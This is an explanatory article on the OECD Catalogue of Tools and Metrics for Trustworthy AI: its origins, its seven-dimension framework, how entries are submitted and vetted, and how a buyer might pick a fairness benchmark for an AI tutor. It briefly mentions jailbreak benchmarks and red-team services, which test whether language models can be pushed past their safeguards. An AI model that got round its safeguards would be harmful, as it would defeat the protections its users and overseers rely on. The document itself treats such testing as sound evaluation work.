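# The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI

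## What the catalogue contains and why it was built

The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is a free public database of software, guidelines, training material and measures for people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that produces economic statistics and policy standards, runs the catalogue on its AI website, OECD.AI. Anyone can submit an entry, which the OECD Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) reviews before publication.

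"Trustworthy" has a specific meaning here. On the page that introduces the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the organisation defines trustworthy systems as those that respect the OECD AI Principles. Forty-two countries adopted these principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed them a month later. Five of them concern values. In the wording of the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), they are:

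- inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations, on matters such as research funding and international co-operation, address governments.

The principles are broad. Under the third, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand and challenge its outcome, but a developer who accepts this still needs a method for producing the explanation. Many such methods existed by 2020, but the OECD complained that information about them was sparse, hard to find and cut off from international policy discussions.

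### From the principles to a database

The OECD AI Policy Observatory, the website also known as OECD.AI, launched on 27 February 2020 (Price, 2020, *New Research Tools*). Early that year the OECD also set up a Network of Experts on AI, and one of the network's working groups looked for practical ways to implement the principles. Its co-chairs were Adam Murray, a US delegate to the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy; Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft; and Barry O'Brien of IBM. The members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and technical bodies, and from May 2020 they met online every three to four weeks.

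In June 2020 the group ran a survey to learn what organisations were already doing to make AI trustworthy. It received 75 submissions, 51% from the private sector and 7% from the public sector. Each expert then reviewed a random batch of six to eight submissions, none from their own organisation, and ranked them by relevance to the principles. This produced 254 reviews, about 3.4 per submission.

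The reviewers repeatedly found the submissions too different to compare. Some were toolkits or guidelines that people outside the original project could use. Others described a single application of AI, such as detecting fraud or disease, and a few did little more than point to a document. The group decided to focus on the reusable submissions, which it called tools, and to develop a common scheme for describing them.

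According to the OECD, a large share of the technical tools came from large firms such as IBM, Google and Microsoft, and two of the group's three co-chairs worked for firms on that list. The ban on reviewing one's own organisation dealt with the most direct conflict of interest, but it could not change the mix of submissions, which depended on who had answered the survey.

The OECD published the resulting framework in June 2021, together with a plan to build a live database based on it during 2021 and 2022. The OECD gives no launch date in its own account of the catalogue, but one use case on its site is dated 21 June 2023, so the database most likely opened to the public between those two dates.

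### Three types of tool

The OECD uses "tool" to mean almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to an employee workshop. Most entries have one or more of three type labels, which the working group developed from the survey.

Technical tools address problems in the AI system itself, such as bias, opaque outputs or vulnerability to attack. One is AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM. The OECD's entry, *IBM AI Fairness 360*, lists over 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. A newer example is the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, uploaded in October 2026. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, built it to test how well large language models withstand prompts written to bypass their safeguards.

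Procedural tools concern how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible for what, which risks staff must check and which records they keep. The 2021 examples include guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office on explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. One entry that the OECD added in November 2026 is a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data. Each point cites the legal article behind it.

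Educational tools build awareness or skills. Finland's free online course Elements of AI, another of the 2021 examples, introduces the public to the basics of AI. A recent entry on the OECD's list covers GovAI, the Australian Government's AI platform, where public servants can practise with several AI models in a secure training environment.

The labels overlap. GovAI appears a second time as a technical tool because the same platform also hosts applications that government developers build. The distinction between a tool and an ordinary application of AI has also become less clear since 2020. FlowMS, an entry from June 2026, analyses meter data to find anomalies in water use in Amazon's buildings. The 2020 working group would probably have excluded it as an application. Someone searching the catalogue for a way to test or govern an AI system therefore has to read the description as well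 as the label.

### Metrics and use cases

A metric is a measure of one property of an AI system, and it often takes the form of a formula. Demographic disparity, one of the metrics on the OECD's list, compares a group's share of the rejected outcomes in a dataset with its share of the accepted ones:

$$DD = \frac{\text{rejected members of the group}}{\text{all rejected}} - \frac{\text{accepted members of the group}}{\text{all accepted}}$$

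Suppose women make up 60% of the applicants a lender turns down and 35% of those it accepts. The disparity is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, and the positive sign means women are over-represented among the refusals. The figure does not show why, and it does not account for differences between the applicants.

Other metrics are more general. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A developer could use it to check whether the data a system now receives still resemble the data it learned from. The list also includes SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's output. SHAP uses an idea from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the input features that contributed to it. These are techniques more than measures, but the OECD's heading for the list includes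 the phrase "metrics and methodologies", which covers both. Metrics and tools also overlap, since a toolkit such as AI Fairness 360 is largely a package of metrics.

The third kind of record is the use case, a user's report of how a tool or metric worked in practice. In the 2020 survey, the same phrase meant an application of AI. Use cases supply the links between records. A tool's page lists the use cases about it and invites readers to add another. A contributor writing about a metric selects that metric on the OECD's form.

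The catalogue's page for the Fairness Compass, a tool that helps developers choose between competing definitions of fairness, links to a use case in human resource management. The use case concerns which definition to apply when the sensitive groups are men and women. It is a sample scenario, so it shows how the tool works but not how it performed for a real employer. Some pages have no use case. The page for *An Ethical Toolkit for Engineering/Design Practice*, for example, has an empty use-case section with an invitation to fill it.

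In 2021 the working group had hoped that each of these records would also name the organisation that used the tool and report the resources the tool actually required, its actual benefits, its strengths and weaknesses, and any risks in using it.

### The seven dimensions of a tool's record

The OECD says its current classification of tools is largely based on the 2021 framework, which has seven dimensions. Knowing these dimensions helps users read an entry quickly and helps contributors see what information to gather.

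| Dimension | What the record holds | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name, link, short summary | What the tool does and where to get it |
| Origin | Developer, type of organisation, country, date of first version | Who made it, and how old it is |
| Categorisation | Technical, procedural or educational; kind of tool, such as toolkit, standard or certification | Whether to expect code, a process or a course |
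| Scope | Technology platform, target users, policy area, geography, people affected, stages of the AI lifecycle | Whether it suits the user's sector, country, staff and stage of work |
| Alignment with principles | Graded relevance to the OECD AI Principles and to European Commission requirements | Which aims it is supposed to serve |
| Adoption potential | Maturity, updating, licence, resources needed, people to involve | What it takes to use, and whether anyone maintains it |
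| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits, enforcement mechanisms | What the maker expects it to achieve, and what backs up its use |

The working group tried the scheme on several real tools, including the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit. A company that wants to check a hiring model for bias would learn from the description that the toolkit measures fairness, under many different definitions, in large machine-learning workflows. It would also learn that the toolkit comes from a private firm and is categorised as technical, so someone on its staff would have to run code.

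Scope takes more thought because it contains the most fields. The framework divides the life of an AI system into six stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and interpretation, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A company whose hiring model is already in use needs a tool that covers operation and monitoring, since a tool for data collection would come too late. Geographic reach also matters. The LinkedIn toolkit is international, whereas two of the sample tools, a Danish data-ethics game and a Norwegian scheme for governing AI at work, are national.

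For alignment, the person filling in the record grades how relevant the tool is to each principle. The grades help users find tools for putting a particular principle into practice. They do less to distinguish tools when many receive similar grades, as in the OECD's report, where five of the seven sample tools were rated highly relevant to human-centred values and to accountability.

Adoption potential is probably the most practical part of the record. Its maturity field runs from "project stage" to "implemented in multiple projects", plus an option for tools that are no longer relevant. In the OECD blog post *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, the working group describes the LinkedIn toolkit as open source and already in use in several projects. A company adopting it would pay no licence fee but would still need people and data. All seven sample tools required medium or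 high domain expertise and data, and low or medium financial resources.

The implementation incentives for each sample tool included at least two promised benefits, most often a lower risk that the AI system fails. The LinkedIn toolkit had no explicit enforcement mechanism, but three of the seven tools did: the Danish game, the Norwegian scheme and an ethics certification from the engineering body IEEE.

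Representatives of the organisations that made the tools supplied these classifications, and the OECD labels the ratings of required resources as subjective. The working group also acknowledged that the framework lets people compare tools but does not assess their quality or completeness. Our hypothetical company could learn from a full record that a toolkit is free, mature and meant for data scientists, and still not know whether its measures of bias are right for hiring.

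On its introductory page, the OECD now justifies having a catalogue by saying that tools are hard to find and that it is even harder to know which are the most effective. The framework's seven dimensions help users find tools but not judge how effective they are. For that, users have to look to the use cases, where somebody has written one, or to evidence from outside the catalogue.

### How large the catalogue is

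No official total appears in the OECD's lists of tools and metrics or in its description of the catalogue. The best figure is from an outside paper, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026), which counted 938 tools on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which are labels or certificates for organisations and systems that meet set criteria.

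They give no count of metrics or use cases. The metrics list has run to at least five pages, with 20 metrics on the fifth, so the total is probably around a hundred or more if the earlier pages are equally full. There is no basis for a similar estimate of use cases.

Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the least common type. The researchers used the OECD's labels without checking each entry, so their findings depend on how accurately contributors and the Secretariat classified the tools. Still, part of the pattern was already present in the 2020 survey, where 61% of submissions addressed transparency and explainability and only 29% addressed inclusive growth and sustainable development.

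The total has probably changed since July 2025, as the OECD adds and removes entries. At least 20 tools on the OECD's list have upload dates between 12 October and 12 November 2026. Thirteen of those are technical and seven are procedural. Only one, a directory of security grades for the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside software, is labelled educational, and it is also labelled technical.

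## How an entry is submitted, checked and kept up to date

People submit entries to the catalogue through a form on the OECD's website, software collects popular projects from GitHub (a site where developers publish code), and partner organisations add records from their own databases. Since May 2026, companies can also propose tools when they report to the OECD on how they manage AI risks. The Secretariat reviews what people submit, but it commits to less checking than the word "vetted" suggests.

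### Submitting a tool

Anyone who knows of a suitable tool may submit it, whether or not they made it, according to the OECD's *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue*. The OECD's form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, has fields for a description of at most 80 words, the tool's background and objectives, an image and links, in that order. The submitter must give at least one link, which can be to a website, a code repository on GitHub or GitLab, a page on Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and data) or a workspace on the chat service Slack. A Slack link alone would be enough, though most readers would find little there to inspect.

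The remaining fields mostly follow the seven dimensions of the 2021 framework. Here is how a developer might complete the form for FairShortlist, a fictional software package that checks hiring models for bias.

| Part of the form | Answer for FairShortlist |
|---|---|
| Description | At most 80 words (see below) |
| Background and objectives | Why the firm built it, which decisions it should inform, how the firm tested it |
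| Links | GitHub repository; optionally, a package page and a related post on the OECD's blog |
| Type | Technical |
| Usage rights and objectives | Free under the MIT licence; fairness |
| Origin | A private company in Ireland |
| Scope | Data scientists and recruiters; any country; verification, and monitoring after deployment |
| Adoptability | One pilot so far; needs Python skills and records of past hiring decisions |
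| Implementation incentives | Earlier discovery of biased shortlists; no enforcement mechanism |
| Keywords | Hiring, bias, fairness |
| Email and relation to the tool | Work address; developer |

The description deserves the most care because it is what people see first when they browse the catalogue. A weak one might read:

> FairShortlist is an AI recruitment platform for organisations of any size. It aims to eliminate bias from recruitment, help employers hire diverse talent and ensure full compliance with AI regulation worldwide.

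A sound one, at 74 words, might read:

> FairShortlist is an open-source Python package, under the MIT licence, for checking hiring models for bias. It reads a file of a model's past decisions and compares the share of applicants shortlisted in each group, by sex and age band. It reports the gaps with confidence intervals and marks groups of fewer than 50 applicants as too small to judge. It does not explain why a gap exists or certify compliance with employment law.

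A recruiter could not tell from the weak version what data the package needs or what it produces, and no software could fulfil the two large promises. The sound version describes the input, the method, the output and two limits, and a reader can check most of it against the code.

Submitters must state their relation to the tool, which matters because a vendor and an independent user have different reasons to praise it. However, readers may not see this information. The catalogue's pages for FlowMS and Fuel iX, two tools discussed below, have a field for the developing organisation but none for the submitter.

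### Submitting a metric or a use case

The form for metrics is shorter, and a link to the main reference satisfies its link requirement, but its guidance is confusing. The OECD's *Submit a metric to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics* defines a metric as something that uses a tool to achieve a goal in a particular context, and asks for an overview of "the use case" in up to 1,000 words. Its examples, fraud prevention and disease detection, also appear on the use-case form, so the OECD probably copied the text from there. A contributor would do better to explain how to apply the metric by giving its formula, the meaning of each term, the range of possible values and the conditions in which the result is misleading.

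For a use case, the contributor selects the tool it illustrates and describes their experience with it, again in up to 1,000 words. The OECD's *Submit a use case to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics* recommends at least two or three full paragraphs and asks for both benefits and problems. It also asks whether the contributor tried other tools and how they compare, the closest any of the three forms comes to requesting a comparative evaluation.

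Contributors of use cases must keep a neutral tone and avoid promotional language, though the tool form has no such rule. The OECD does not seem to enforce the use case rule strictly. One summary on its list of use cases credits a freelancer-matching system from the company Shakers with "ensuring precise personal and professional talent-client matches within its vast community". The next summary simply reports that someone applied a bias detection tool to a disinformation classifier.

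### Automated collection

Software submits many of the technical tools in the catalogue. According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it retrieves AI-related projects from GitHub and classifies them. It selects projects by their numbers of stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and forks, which are copies that developers make to work on. ChatGPT then fills in the relevant AI principles, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users, and its answers are later reviewed. The OECD does not say who does this review or how many errors it finds. Papademas and colleagues' counts of the tools that serve each objective therefore probably depend partly on ChatGPT's judgements.

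The OECD gives two different thresholds for popularity. It says most of the technical tools are GitHub projects in the 99th percentile for forks and stars, but it describes automated collection as using the 90th percentile for each AI principle. If 5,000 projects dealt with fairness, about 50 would qualify under the higher threshold and about 500 under the lower one. Both figures could be right if the 99th percentile refers to all of GitHub, where most projects attract little attention, and the 90th only to projects that match a principle. The OECD does not offer this explanation, and the page gave both figures in April and July 2026.

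With either threshold, the method favours projects that many developers have noticed, which tend to be older, general-purpose toolkits, especially from well-known companies. It disadvantages new methods, as well as tools for a small profession or a single country's law. It cannot find code hosted elsewhere, and it is a poor way to find guidelines and courses. Popularity is also weak evidence that a tool measures what it is supposed to, and a project can keep its stars long after its developers stop maintaining it.

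The open form partly makes up for this. One entry from October 2026, xsoft comply, is an early-stage product that helps developers keep records under South Korea's AI Basic Act, and it would probably not have passed a popularity test.

The OECD's automated source of new metrics has closed. The organisation says it finds them through Papers with Code, a database that linked research papers to their code and listed the benchmarks and metrics they used, and that it uses ChatGPT to label some of the results. Meta shut the site down in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026). CodeSOTA runs a competing site, but the course provider Coursera gives a similar account. It says the surviving archives contain nothing newer than July 2025 and the old address now leads to Trending Papers on Hugging Face, the official successor.

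Trending Papers links popular research to code, but it does not continue the old leaderboards, which matched each task and dataset with a metric. The OECD still named Papers with Code as its source in July 2026, a year after the site closed. It may have switched to another source without updating the page. If it has not, automated collection can supply only metrics from before mid-2025, and people have to submit any newer ones.

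Partners also add entries. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, Khullar announced that the Hub would add AI standards from its own database and keep adding new ones as they appeared.

### Company reports and the batch of June 2026

The newest way to submit an entry is through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. Participating organisations report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes their reports. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework. Many questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where a company can name an existing catalogue entry or submit a new one.

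On 3 June, the day after the OECD demonstrated the new version at a ministerial meeting, at least eight tools appeared in the catalogue, several of them company products. Most match products in reports that companies had published the year before:

- Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions FlowMS, the water-monitoring system described earlier. It also discusses a safety evaluation of Amazon's model Nova Premier, which received its own entry on 4 June.
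- Fujitsu, in its April 2025 report of the same title, names AI Ethics for Fairness, as well as a vulnerability scanner and a guardrail for language models that share one entry in the catalogue.
- TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, also reported in April 2025. It describes SegMate, a toolkit for analysing satellite images, and links to the website of its Fuel iX platform.
- Salesforce, reporting the same month, names the AI Energy Score and a benchmark of language models for managing customer relations. The catalogue lists an "Agentic Benchmark for CRM", apparently a later version.

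Only the eighth entry, an "AI red team service", has no clear match in these four reports.

The OECD does not appear to have explained this batch of entries. Most likely, the OECD or the companies used the old reports to add tools in time for the launch. Some companies may instead have proposed their tools while testing the new version, which the OECD had piloted with organisations from seven countries. The entries cannot have come from published version 2.0 reports, because the OECD dates the first reports after the launch to 2 October 2026.

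The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" Hiroshima reports before publishing them. If a product is then added to the catalogue from one of these reports, the Secretariat's vetting may be the first outside check on the company's description of it.

The results in this batch were uneven. Amazon's report credits FlowMS with "accelerating business decarbonization", whereas the OECD's *FlowMS* mentions only finding leaks and unusual water use, so somebody chose more modest wording. The OECD's page on the TELUS platform, *Fule iX*, is worse, with three faults that a careful proofreader would have caught: it misspells the product's name in the title, has a tag for "large langage models" and advertises tools to "ignite" a company's generative AI initiatives.

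### What the vetting covers

The OECD's descriptions of its checks seem to contradict each other. On its page about the catalogue, the OECD says the Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in the disclaimer at the foot of the tool listings, it describes the tools and metrics as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The OECD's *Information Transparency Disclosures* add that the organisation and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of third-party information.

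Part of the contradiction disappears if the OECD vets the entry and the disclaimer covers the tool. Someone at the OECD would read the description of FairShortlist, but nobody there would run the package on hiring data. However, the disclosures also cover the information in the entry. If the developer wrote that 200 employers used FairShortlist, the OECD would not commit to contacting any of them, so checking an entry for "accuracy" must involve less than fact-checking it.

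In these statements, the OECD promises that its staff will look at a submission before publishing it. They can presumably reject or correct an entry that is off topic, incomplete, promotional or obviously wrong. They may also follow the link and compare the entry with the tool's own documentation, but the OECD does not commit to this. It asks contributors to check that what they submit is true and warns users to expect errors and omissions. The OECD does not give grounds for rejection or say how long a review takes, either in the forms or in its account of the process.

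Vendors can make a listing sound like an endorsement. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and bias audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, which the company called "the approved tools". The OECD had agreed to list them, and it states in its disclosures that inclusion is not an endorsement or a recommendation. A buyer who sees such a claim should ask the vendor for test results.

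### Plainer descriptions since October 2026

The Secretariat may have begun to edit entries more heavily in autumn 2026. The 20 entries at the top of the OECD's list in August, uploaded between 3 June and 27 August, vary widely in style. One describes a cloud platform in 13 words. Others read like promotion, with claims that Spain's public AI infrastructure "ensures digital sovereignty" and that Australian public servants can learn in a "secure, risk-free environment". None of the 20 includes an explicit disclaimer.

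The top 20 entries in November, uploaded between 12 October and 12 November, are much more alike. Nineteen open by naming the tool and saying what it is, compared with 11 in August. Most then describe in short, factual sentences what the tool takes in, does and produces. Three contain explicit disclaimers: xsoft comply "does not certify compliance", a dataset on the EU AI Act "is not legal advice", and a security checklist based on the work of OWASP, a software security organisation, is not endorsed by OWASP.

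The spelling also suggests that one editor, or one piece of editing software, now rewrites submissions in the OECD's house style. The August entries mix "organizations" with "organisations", as one would expect from contributors in many countries. The November entries use British spelling throughout, even for TrustLLM, a toolkit that the catalogue lists as American and as having an "MIT licence".

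This is an inference, since the OECD does not appear to have announced any change. The two lists also contain different kinds of tool, and the June batch makes up nearly half of the August list. Not every entry follows the new style, as two November entries from CREST, a cybersecurity industry body, still refer to promoting "trust, transparency and accountability".

If the OECD does now edit this way, descriptions are easier to compare, but users can no longer recognise some vendor-written entries by their boastful wording. An edited description can still rest on the same unverified information.

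### Updating and removal

Each live entry's page has a "Modify this tool" link for proposing changes. The OECD also holds a "biannual" review, when it encourages organisations to update their entries and submit new ones, with help from the business, civil society and trade union bodies that advise it. The OECD does not specify whether "biannual" means twice a year, which is the usual meaning, or every two years. It says it will remove any initiative that goes two years without an update, so the owner of a neglected entry would get about four reminders before removal if reviews happen twice a year, but might get only one or none if they happen every two years.

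It is also unclear what has to be updated. Stable software or a published standard may need no changes for years, but its owner would presumably still have to revise or confirm the entry to keep it listed. There may be no one to do this for entries that the OECD's software collected from GitHub, since the developers did not submit them and may not know they exist.

Outsiders can hardly test whether the OECD applies the rule. The list gives each tool's upload date, but the owner may have revised the entry since then, and the pages for FlowMS and Fuel iX have no field for the date of the last update. The use case from June 2023 is still in the catalogue, but the rule refers to "initiatives" and may not cover use cases. The OECD has been slow to update its own page about the catalogue, which still named Papers with Code a year after the site closed.

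A submitter should revisit the entry at least once a year, and whenever the tool's licence, link or capabilities change. Someone choosing a tool should follow the link and look for the latest release and any unanswered bug reports, because being listed in the catalogue does not show that anyone still maintains the tool.

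## How practitioners and public bodies use the catalogue

A listing is only a lead, so most of the work of choosing a tool takes place outside the catalogue. A public body or company that has a particular AI system to check can proceed in seven steps:

1. State the system, the possible harm and the stage of the AI lifecycle in a sentence or two.
2. Filter the catalogue, loosely at first.
3. Read each promising entry for what the tool takes in and what it produces.
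4. Open the tool's own documentation, such as its paper, code and licence.
5. Look for use cases and for validation, meaning evidence that the tool measures what it is supposed to measure.
6. Run a small trial on the system in question.
7. Record the choice, the alternatives and the reasons.

### Choosing a test for an AI tutor

Suppose a school authority plans to buy an AI tutor, a chatbot that helps pupils aged 13 to 15 solve problems. The potential harm is that it teaches pupils of some backgrounds worse than others, and the authority wants to check for this at the verification and validation stage, before any pupil uses the product.

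Filtering by that stage would be a mistake, because only five of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's list in November 2026 showed a lifecycle stage. Of the four candidates below, only TrustLLM did, so a strict filter would probably have hidden the one tool that fits.

| Entry, with 2026 upload date | What it examines | What it needs | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EduFair-Bench, 5 November | Whether teaching quality changes with the pupil's profile | A tutor that can converse with a simulated pupil | Measures the harm directly |
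| FAIRLENS, 6 November | Judgements about people in photographs | A model that accepts images | Wrong task |
| TrustLLM, 12 October | General trustworthiness of language models | A language model | Too general |
| AI Bias Auditing Tool, 4 November | Differences in approval rates between groups | A table with a sensitive attribute and an outcome | Wrong kind of data |

The FAIRLENS entry mentions fairness across gender, race and age, but its tests do not closely match tutoring. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on photographs of adults aged 25 to 65, with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. One result is still useful to the authority. Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap between groups in how often it gave people a role or status that the photograph could not support, but only because it did this 99% of the time. A tutor that taught every group equally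 badly would also show small gaps, so the authority should check the overall quality of the teaching as well.

TrustLLM covers six areas, including truthfulness, safety and fairness. According to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), TrustLLM's truthfulness tests use existing question sets, and its safety tests include jailbreak attacks. A vendor might use TrustLLM to choose the language model for an AI tutor, but the results would not show whether the finished tutor gives immigrant pupils fewer hints than other pupils.

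The AI Bias Auditing Tool would suit a different question, such as whether software recommends fewer girls for an advanced class. The tool relies on an approval column, which tutoring conversations do not have. The authority could create one by marking whether the tutor gave away the answer in each conversation, but doing so is the difficult part. The tool also runs in Google Colab, a cloud service, so the authority would have to settle data protection questions before uploading pupils' records.

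### What to check in the EduFair-Bench paper

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors on the same maths, physics and chemistry problems with the same simulated pupil. In the main test, the only thing that changed was what the tutor was told about the pupil's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another language model judged whether the tutor recognised mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the pupil something to do and corrected errors gently.

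To compare two profiles, the researchers took the difference in score on each problem, ranked the differences by size and calculated a rank-biserial correlation:

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

Here $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks where the first profile scored higher, and $W^-$ is the sum where the second did. With four problems, if the first profile scored higher on the two with the largest differences and the second on the two with the smallest, r is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A value of 0 means the results favour neither profile. r measures how consistently the results favour one profile, but not how much a pupil loses.

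First language and immigration background produced the largest gaps. The researchers treat an r of 0.10 or more, in either direction, as meaningful. DeepSeek-R1-70B had an average r of 0.281 for first language in physics. Llama-3.1-8B showed little bias when told a pupil's background directly, but when given only names, its average r in physics reached 0.205 for names that differed in both gender and ethnicity.

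These averages need careful interpretation, partly because they ignore the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps cannot cancel out. In the detailed results for gender, only 10 of the 75 comparisons have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and chance alone would produce about four. For first language the number is 21, so the evidence of a real difference is considerably stronger.

The averages also don't show what "worse" means. In DeepSeek's physics results for first language, the tutor gave more step-by-step guidance to the group whose mistakes it recognised less often. The authority should decide beforehand whether guidance or recognising mistakes matters more, and check in the researchers' code which group a positive figure favours.

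It should also check several limits of the method:

- **The pupil is simulated.** A language model plays a struggling, unmotivated teenager, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such models make different errors from real pupils and seek help differently. In the main test the simulated pupil also writes the same way whatever its supposed first language. A tutor that misunderstands learners' English could therefore pass.
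- **The judge is a language model.** Its agreement with human markers ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the skill, but this rests on 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations. The researchers seem to have refined their marking rules on the same conversations, which would flatter the result.
- **The authority's tutor is probably not among the five tested.** The published scores cannot stand in for a test of the product it intends to buy.
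- **The main test varies one trait at a time.** The researchers warn that nobody can predict the treatment of low-income immigrant girls, for example, by adding up the separate results for income, immigration and gender.

Zhao and colleagues say the benchmark is "not intended as a certification of fairness". The catalogue's entry leaves out that warning, though it mentions the simulated pupil and the AI judge.

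For a trial, the authority could run each of 50 maths problems with two first-language profiles, for a total of 100 conversations. The analysis requires at least 15 paired problems, but a sample that small would leave the results very uncertain. The trial should reveal the profile as the real product would, whether through a name or a school record. Teachers could rewrite some of the pupil's messages in realistic learner English and read a sample of the conversations without knowing the profiles.

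The record of the decision can be short:

> We chose EduFair-Bench because it compares how a tutor teaches pupils with different profiles. FAIRLENS tests judgements about faces, TrustLLM tests language models in general, and the AI Bias Auditing Tool needs a table of outcomes. EduFair-Bench does not cover learner English, so two teachers also reviewed 60 conversations. We will repeat the test if the vendor changes the model.

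With the results added, this note would make a good use case for the catalogue.

### What the partner organisations contribute

Public bodies can use the catalogue to share AI assurance methods. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The OECD names about ten partners, but its list does not show which of them are still active.

The UK government has made the best-documented contribution of use cases. In June 2023 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) launched the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a collection of case studies from different sectors. According to the CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023), companies had told the centre that even when they wanted to assure their systems, they often did not know which techniques existed. The UK later agreed to contribute the case studies to the catalogue. The OECD announced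 them as "vetted use cases", but *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guidance page from the UK's technology department (DSIT), warns that including a case study is not a government endorsement.

It is unclear whether case studies still reach the catalogue. The department published a new page for the Portfolio in January 2025, and the OECD still lists it as a partner, but under the old CDEI name. Neither organisation says how many case studies were transferred or when. Readers who want the full collection can search the Portfolio itself.

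The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads with Britain's standards and measurement bodies, has added standards to the catalogue since 2024. It sends only published standards that focus on AI, according to Khullar. Drafts stay in the Hub's own database, as do standards on related matters such as cybersecurity and software engineering. This matters to a company preparing for the EU AI Act, because some of the standards it will need are still in development. Khullar promised continuous updates, but the catalogue's 20 newest entries included no standards from the Hub in either August or November 2026. The Hub may have stopped sending standards, or it may have had no new ones to send.

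**The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** is first in the OECD's list of partners, but the OECD does not say what it contributed. NIST influences recent entries indirectly, through tool developers who use its work. For example, one toolkit from August 2026 helps developers match their test evidence to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

Business at OECD, which represents employers, contributed seven company case studies in March 2022. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) presents the studies, which are based on structured interviews with Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. The companies were describing their own tools, so the studies are weak evidence of effectiveness, but they do report some limits. AXA's Fairness Compass, for instance, worked only for classification problems, such as accepting or rejecting an applicant,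 and did not help with the technical work of applying the chosen fairness measure. Meta had expected one method to work for every version of its tool for explaining why users see particular content, but it developed a different one for each case.

**The Trade Union Advisory Committee** helps with the biannual review, but the OECD does not credit it with any particular tool or use case. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from a national research programme, provides some evidence that the reviews take place. It puts the catalogue at over 1,000 tools, but a footnote gives the number as 939 on 31 July 2025, after withdrawals at the latest review. The paper does not mention what part the unions played.

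### Official citations and evidence of use

The clearest official citation is in the UK guidance on the Portfolio, where DSIT sends readers to the catalogue to learn about tools and metrics for AI assurance and calls it a "one-stop-shop". The learning site of AI Singapore, a national AI programme, also directs readers there. Neither source reports that anyone chose a different tool, rejected a supplier or changed an AI system because of the catalogue.

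No regulator or procurement rule appears to require a catalogue listing or accept one as proof of compliance. The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closest to making the catalogue part of an official process, because companies can name catalogue entries in their answers, but reporting is voluntary.

The OECD's newest product for governments, the *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, helps officials identify gaps in their national AI policies and find examples from other countries. It draws on 2,297 policy initiatives, 1,808 OECD reports and 58 blog posts, but not on the catalogue. The omission is understandable, because the toolkit is meant for finding policies rather than software. Still, an official who uses it to look for guidance on responsible deployment will not find the catalogue's tools there.

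Evidence from practitioners is also scarce. RAi UK found little sign that the tools in the catalogue are widely used, and only limited evidence that they benefit businesses. Its paper grew out of an online workshop in April 2025 with people from government, industry and research projects that build such tools. The workshop is a reasonable source of explanations, but it did not measure use, and companies could be using the tools regularly without reporting it.

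The participants' explanations fit the tutor example. They said users struggle to choose among many toolkits with similar aims, and that tools often lack guidance for real situations. Small companies also lack the time and money to adopt them. The participants thought more case studies showing better outcomes would help.

One project at the workshop showed how researchers could collect such evidence. Delivery managers at Kainos, an IT company, received cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered weekly surveys for eight weeks. They found the cards helpful for structuring discussions but worried about the extra time involved and how clients would react. A similar study could follow people who search the catalogue and record which tools they open, try and keep.

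### How vendors present a listing

Vendors can use the catalogue for publicity. Holistic AI named five "approved tools" in an announcement dated 30 March 2023. They included a software library, but also bias audits and a "bespoke" risk audit, which are services. Anyone can inspect the library's code, but the quality of a bespoke audit depends on who carries it out and for which client, so nobody could approve it in advance from a short description.

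A year later, Holistic AI (2024) said more accurately in a press release that the OECD's catalogue had "included" its products, though it also said they had been "integrated" into the catalogue.

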